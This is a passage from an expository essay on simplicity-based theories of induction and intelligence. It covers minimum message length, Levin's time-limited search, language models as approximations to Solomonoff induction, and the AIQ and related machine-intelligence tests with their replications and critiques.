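The reference machine can serve as the model for the simplest-labelling algorithm, which does well if the correct rule is short on that machine. Some version of the no free lunch theorem still holds, since any algorithm that works from data alone fails on some problem that another algorithm solves. Whether the world's rules are short leads back to David Hume's problem of induction, because the past success of simple rules supports their future success only if the future resembles the past.

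Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, checked whether existing datasets are simple by using neural networks to compress their labels. A label takes one bit to store if the trained network gives it a probability of 1/2, and about 0.014 bits if the probability is 0.99. They added the size of the compressed network and the decoding program to the size of the compressed labels. For two collections of images and most of the tables they tried, the total was well below the space needed to list the labels directly, which is almost impossible with random labels. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of data unrelated to images, such as airline delays, with each entry presented as a pixel.

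This is strong evidence that a uniform distribution does not describe the data sets that researchers use. It is weaker evidence about problems in general, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

### Minimum message length

Nobody can run the simplest-labelling algorithm, since KM is incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software. Several of the volume's statistical chapters use minimum message length (MML), which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. MML minimises the length of its two-part message, where H is the hypothesis and D the data:

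length = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. Suppose it takes one bit to say that a coin is fair, and five bits to say that it is biased and give its rate of heads. If 90 of 100 tosses are heads, the fair-coin message takes 101 bits. Stating a rate of 0.9 shortens the description of the tosses to 47 bits, for a total of 52, so MML selects the biased coin. With 55 heads, stating a rate of 0.55 saves less than one bit on the tosses but takes four more bits to state the hypothesis, so MML selects the fair coin.

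In *Minimum Message Length Analysis of the Behrens–Fisher Problem* (2013), Makalic and Schmidt use this trade-off to decide whether two populations have the same mean. They compare a message that states one shared mean with a message that states two. The second mean is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than the length it adds. They restrict the range of possible means in a way that gives a test without heavy numerical integration. Schmidt's own chapter, *Minimum Message Length Order Selection and Parameter Estimation of Moving Average Models* (2013), uses the method to decide how many recent random shocks a time series model should include. In *Minimum Message Length Autoregressive Moving Average Model Order Selection* (2021), Fang, Dowe and colleagues tested MML on a broader family of such models. The models selected with MML mostly had lower prediction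 errors than those selected with four standard criteria. Dowe has long advocated MML, but the study does compare the methods directly on forecasts.

Exact MML is usually too hard to compute, so statisticians use approximations, whose properties may not carry over to the exact method. A well-known success for MML was the Neyman–Scott problem, which involves many small groups of measurements with different means and a common variance. Many standard methods never converge on the correct variance, however many groups are measured. Wallace and Dowe showed that MML does. Brand (2016), in *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott*, objects that they had analysed two approximations, and argues that MML itself does not converge on the correct variance.

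MML also differs from Solomonoff induction in keeping only one hypothesis. Suppose the best hypothesis has 40 per cent of the probability and predicts 0, while three others have 20 per cent each and predict 1. MML would predict 0, but an average over all four gives 1 a probability of 60 per cent. According to Özkural, Wallace and Dowe considered Solomonoff's method suited to prediction and MML to inference, which aims to find a single explanation. Lattimore and Hutter raise a point that matters more to the no free lunch dispute. When labels involve no chance, every hypothesis that fits the data gives them a probability of 1. The second part of the message then has zero length, so the choice depends entirely on P(H), for which MML offers no general rule. In that setting, MML provides a way to apply a preference for simplicity but doesn't explain why a particular preference is right.

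### Searching under a time limit

Another way to make Solomonoff's theory computable is to limit the time a program may take. In *Universal Heuristics*, Levin (2013) uses this idea to explore how people solve problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In many of these problems, including finding mathematical proofs, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but may take very long to find one. Finding a short description of data is similar, because running a short, time-limited program soon shows whether it prints the data. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

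Levin had found an optimal search method for all such problems by 1972. It tries candidate programs in order of score, which is a program's length in bits plus the base-two logarithm of its running time. A 20-bit program that takes about 1,000 steps has a score of 30, the same as a 10-bit program that takes about a million. Trying all programs with scores up to k takes about 2ᵏ steps. No other algorithm can be faster by more than a constant factor, even on a chosen subset of cases.

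The constant may be enormous, because every unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, asks whether any algorithm for the hardest problems of this kind is so good that nobody can make it ten times faster, even on some infinite set of cases. He suspects the constants are modest, because brains that evolved for jumping in trees can prove theorems. This evidence is only suggestive, since mathematicians also draw on centuries of earlier work. In his chapter, Levin allows for this earlier work by letting the programs consult a library or the internet, which could make them much shorter.

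Özkural shows how large the constant can be. If the solution is a 400-bit program, the search takes about 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running that program, which is physically impossible. Following a proposal of Solomonoff's, he lets the search reuse earlier solutions. If two solutions have b bits of information in common, finding the first can speed up the search for the second by a factor of up to 2ᵇ. His system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds without reuse. It found a program for the fourth power 272 times faster because it could build the program from two calls to a squaring routine. That speedup corresponds to only about eight bits, so a 400-bit problem would need dozens of them. Reuse also helps only if the next problem has something in common with the earlier ones.

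### Language models as approximations

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a large language model approximates the Solomonoff prior, M. For any text x, they build a program from a trained model, a compressed copy of x and a random seed. The program uses the model to decompress x and then continue it. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed copy. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives M̄(x), which cannot exceed M(x) because M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x. Reducing the model's prediction error raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

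The argument proves less than the title suggests. M̄ would stay below M even if the model were useless and gave every possible next word the same probability. Better compression by any kind of predictor would raise M̄. Wan and Mei don't bound the gap between M̄ and M, and Li and Teng's results show that even a small gap can invalidate the guarantee for some complex sources.

The size of the model is another difficulty. Wan and Mei build the model's weights into the reference machine, so the weights add nothing to a program's length. Eight billion weights of 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits, and leaving them out of the count could change M by a factor of up to about 2 to the power of 128 billion. The result therefore concerns a machine that already contains everything the model has learned. The derivation also adds two bits to the compressed text for every token (a word or part of a word),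 so by that formula M̄ falls further below M as the text grows. The coding method that Goldblum and colleagues use would fix this, since it needs only about two extra bits for the whole text.

Wan and Mei also tested a prediction they draw from the theory. They gave each of four language models ten worked examples, either ones it found hard or ones it found easy, before asking it to classify texts. Hard examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain, in detecting spam, was from 76.6 to 90.1 per cent, and the smallest was a tenth of a percentage point. But they did not compare these results with those from randomly chosen examples, and many theories of learning would predict that a model gains more from examples it gets wrong.

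Goldblum and colleagues tested the preference for simplicity more directly. They defined small languages for generating number sequences, in which they could measure complexity exactly. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave simpler sequences exponentially higher probabilities, and larger versions of the model showed a stronger preference. Untrained language models with random weights also preferred simple sequences, so some of the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training text. These experiments support a preference similar to Solomonoff's, but they do not show that the models weight hypotheses as his prior does.

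## A test of machine intelligence that can be run

A preference for simplicity can also determine how much each task in an intelligence test should count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used it this way in their universal intelligence measure, proposed in 2007. After surveying some 70 informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers, they argued that many share the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

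To make this exact, they used the same kind of environments that AIXI faces. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed one. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same kind of weighted sum.

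Nobody can calculate this score for a real agent. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives three reasons: there are infinitely many environments, the agent's interaction with each never ends, and K is incomputable. The score also depends on the reference machine.

### Random programs as tasks

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. Legg was then at the new company DeepMind and Joel Veness at the University of Alberta. They called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. An unrelated framework from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient, has the same abbreviation and measures how complex and how similar the domains in a benchmark are.

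Their main step was to get rid of K. The test generates a program by choosing random bits until the program is complete, so a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). It does this N times, runs the agent once in the environment that each program defines, and averages the results:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that the agent actually earned with program pᵢ. The formula has no weights because the sampling already picks short programs more often, so multiplying each result by 2^(−ℓ) would count simplicity twice.

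The new weights differ slightly from the old ones because, as in the Solomonoff prior, every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest. This saves a great deal of computing, but the test uses only the length of one program that produces the environment and never measures the environment's complexity.

Legg and Veness wrote the environments in an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller that makes random programs easy to generate. Of its eight symbols, two move a pointer left or right along a tape of cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell by one, one reads input, one writes output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

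In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and the test places it on the program's input tape along with earlier actions. The program then runs. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the agent's observation. A very simple program might copy the latest action to the output as the reward. The best policy is then always to choose the highest-numbered action, but the agent has to discover this by trial and error.

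Some programs never finish, so the test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent stay within the limit. The limit excludes environments that are simple to describe but slow to compute, although Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect when they raised it. They also discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write, and removed pairs of instructions that cancel out.

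The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of every reward. Suppose an environment gives a randomly acting agent an average reward of 30 per cycle. The reversed version gives it −30, because the agent ignores its rewards and behaves the same way in both. A random agent therefore has an expected score of zero. An agent that learns can do well in both versions. If one action gives a reward of 100 and another gives −100, the agent will settle on the first action in the normal version and on the second in the reversed one.

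Rewards also average out to zero in environments where the agent's actions do not affect them. The best achievable score is therefore below 100 by an unknown amount, so a score of 50 does not mean that an agent did half as well as possible.

The test uses episodes of fixed length and counts early and late rewards equally. Discounting later rewards would give the most weight to the period when the agent has learned least. To reduce the effect of luck in the sampling, Legg and Veness ran each program with and without the reversal. They also grouped programs by length and other features, and sampled more from the groups with the most variable results. They weighted each group by its true share so that the extra sampling did not bias the score.

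### The first results

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq records the average reward for each action and usually picks the best, ignoring its observations. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model from a limited stretch of recent history and planning with random simulations of possible futures.

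The main experiment used a tape with five symbols and 10,000 sampled programs, with fewer for MC-AIXI because it needs much more computing. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked from lowest to highest were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Attempts to fix this failed. In episodes of 50,000 cycles, more simulation consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting it use a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

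A sensible ranking is encouraging but limited evidence that the test measures intelligence, because the researchers could only compare it with what they already believed about the agents. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. They had also tuned the agents' settings on the test itself. Legg had developed one of the two top agents, HLQ(λ), with Hutter, and Veness had developed the other, MC-AIXI, with colleagues.

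Legg and Veness worried most about the choice of reference machine. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, while one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They took some hope from BF being "the first and only reference machine that we tried", since a first attempt would probably not have produced sensible results if such results were rare. They also reported similar results with two, ten and 20 symbols, with more cells for observations, and with the order of reward and observation swapped, but these were all versions of BF, so the evidence still covers only one machine.

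### What happened when others ran it

*Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) describes a replication with newly sampled programs. With five symbols, the best scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, each with a margin of error of 1.8. The ranking by best score stayed the same.

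Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI, and the settings greatly affect its score. He tried 840 combinations in episodes of 100,000 cycles. When he grouped them by their most influential settings, the average score was about 27 in the worst group and 52 in the best. Scores differed less between agents than between configurations of the same agent. An AIQ score therefore applies to an agent with particular settings, and comparing two methods fairly requires a lot of computation to find the best settings for each.

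The number of available actions also mattered, contrary to the original report. When Vadinský increased it from two to 20, every agent except Freq scored lower, MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the ranking changed. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too specific to five symbols. The changed scores and ranking weaken the argument that the results are robust to small changes in the reference machine. Adding observation cells made little difference, except to MC-AIXI. In the published version of the replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable but may not be complex enough, because it finds only small differences between agents.

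A later experiment is consistent with that concern. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two policy-gradient agents, vanilla policy gradient and the more refined proximal policy optimisation. Policy-gradient agents adjust their behaviour directly towards whatever has earned more reward. All the agents reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed greatly when they had little. The policy-gradient agents started lower than Q-learning, and proximal policy optimisation improved faster than the vanilla method. Vadinský and Zeman regard this as evidence that the test is useful, because earlier research had found the same pattern. That is fair for speed of learning, but the similar maximum scores could mean either that the methods are equally capable or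 that the environments are too simple to separate them.

### Letter series and adaptive tests

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had already built a test on the same theory in 1998. Their C-test asks for the next letter in a series such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the series alternates between letters that go backwards (a, z, y, x) and letters that advance two at a time (a, c, e, g). This item has a difficulty of 12, measured by the score that orders programs in Levin's search. The test uses only series that have no alternative explanation of similar complexity, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

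People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But other researchers then showed that fairly simple, specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that the C-test captures at most a part of intelligence. Legg and Veness object that a fixed series leaves out exploration. The test-taker never has to decide whether an unfamiliar action is worth trying, as AIXI did with the two levers, because no answer changes what comes next. If intelligence means achieving goals, this is a serious omission. The C-test does measure how difficult each item is, which AIQ does not, but this takes a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

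Dowe, who edited the memorial volume, and Hernández-Orallo wanted an interactive test but thought that the universal intelligence measure gave simple environments far too much weight. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would receive about 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that mastered everything below 20 bits and failed at everything else would score higher than one that did reasonably well everywhere. AIQ has a milder form of this problem. Almost 40 per cent of its usable programs have ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share have 20 or more, and Legg and Veness found many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible.

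The anytime test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed adapts to the agent. It uses only environments in which a random agent scores zero on average and the agent can always still affect its future rewards. It begins with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at about the current level.
2. Let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
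3. Multiply the level by 1 + R/2, and the time limit by 1.5.

An agent at level 8 that earns 0.5 moves up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 drops to level 6. The time limit reaches about a second after 34 rounds, so the same procedure can suit very fast programs and slow animals. An examiner can stop the test at any point and use the average of all the rewards as the score. Speed therefore affects the score when the test is short, whereas the universal intelligence measure gives a quick agent and a slow one the same score if they earn the same rewards.

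The scoring rule has a weakness. If an agent's level stops rising, its rewards from then on must average roughly zero, so in a long test its score will drift towards that of a random agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to avoid this because complex environments also contain simple patterns that an agent can exploit, but they had not confirmed that this holds for the measure of complexity they use.

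*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a simplified version of the test with a fixed number of steps. The agent moves around a small network of cells in which two other characters, Good and Evil, follow the same pattern of moves and leave positive and negative rewards behind them. After 10,000 steps in one example, the average reward was about 0 for a random agent, just under 0.5 for an agent that followed Good, about 0.63 for Q-learning, and about 0.83 for an "oracle" that could see Good's next move. Across many environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity increased, while the other agents' scores hardly changed.

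Legg and Veness object that these environments do not come from random programs on a universal machine. They add that people did no better in them than simple Q-learning, and suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. A test on which people only match such a basic program does not measure most of what we usually mean by intelligence. AIQ could have the same problem, since Legg and Veness tested only programs and could not make sense of many of the longer environments themselves.

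### Is reward a good definition of intelligence?

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) judges definitions by four criteria from Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who taught Solomonoff probability: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. Chen discusses reward maximisation separately from Legg and Hutter's definition, but several objections to reward maximisation also apply to their definition, because their universal intelligence measure is a sum of rewards.

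One objection uses the marshmallow experiment, in which children who resist eating a sweet get more sweets later. Chen argues that counting rewards at every step favours greed, while counting them only at the end cannot distinguish foresight from luck. The universal intelligence measure largely avoids both problems because it counts the total reward, so an agent can score higher by waiting, and an agent that succeeds by luck in one environment is unlikely to do so in thousands.

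Chen's objection about comparing people with machines is harder to answer. A program may pursue only the score, while a person may play a puzzle game for enjoyment and accept a lower score. The person's lower score could then reflect different motives rather than lower ability. The measure assumes that all agents pursue the reward, which is true by design for the agents that Legg and Veness tested but not for people.

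Chen finds Legg and Hutter's definition too broad, because viruses that infect several species and tardigrades that survive freezing also cope with varied environments, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent. This objection is weaker against a numerical score than against a yes-or-no definition, because an organism that survives in a few harsh places can still score very low across all computable environments.

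Chen also points out that nobody can test an agent in every environment, so the environments tested may be unrepresentative. Random sampling solves part of this problem, just as a poll of a few thousand voters can estimate the views of millions. But AIQ samples from short BF programs, and none of the experiments shows that success on these predicts success at anything people care about. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This resembles AIXI, which adds action to Solomonoff induction.

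In 2026, researchers usually compare the most advanced AI models on tasks that people have chosen. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the scores to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. The universal intelligence measure instead fixes each environment's weight before any agent is tested. An index like Epoch's is closer to useful work than AIQ is, but it also has limits. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither of the index's top two models met the standard the group sets for its employees.
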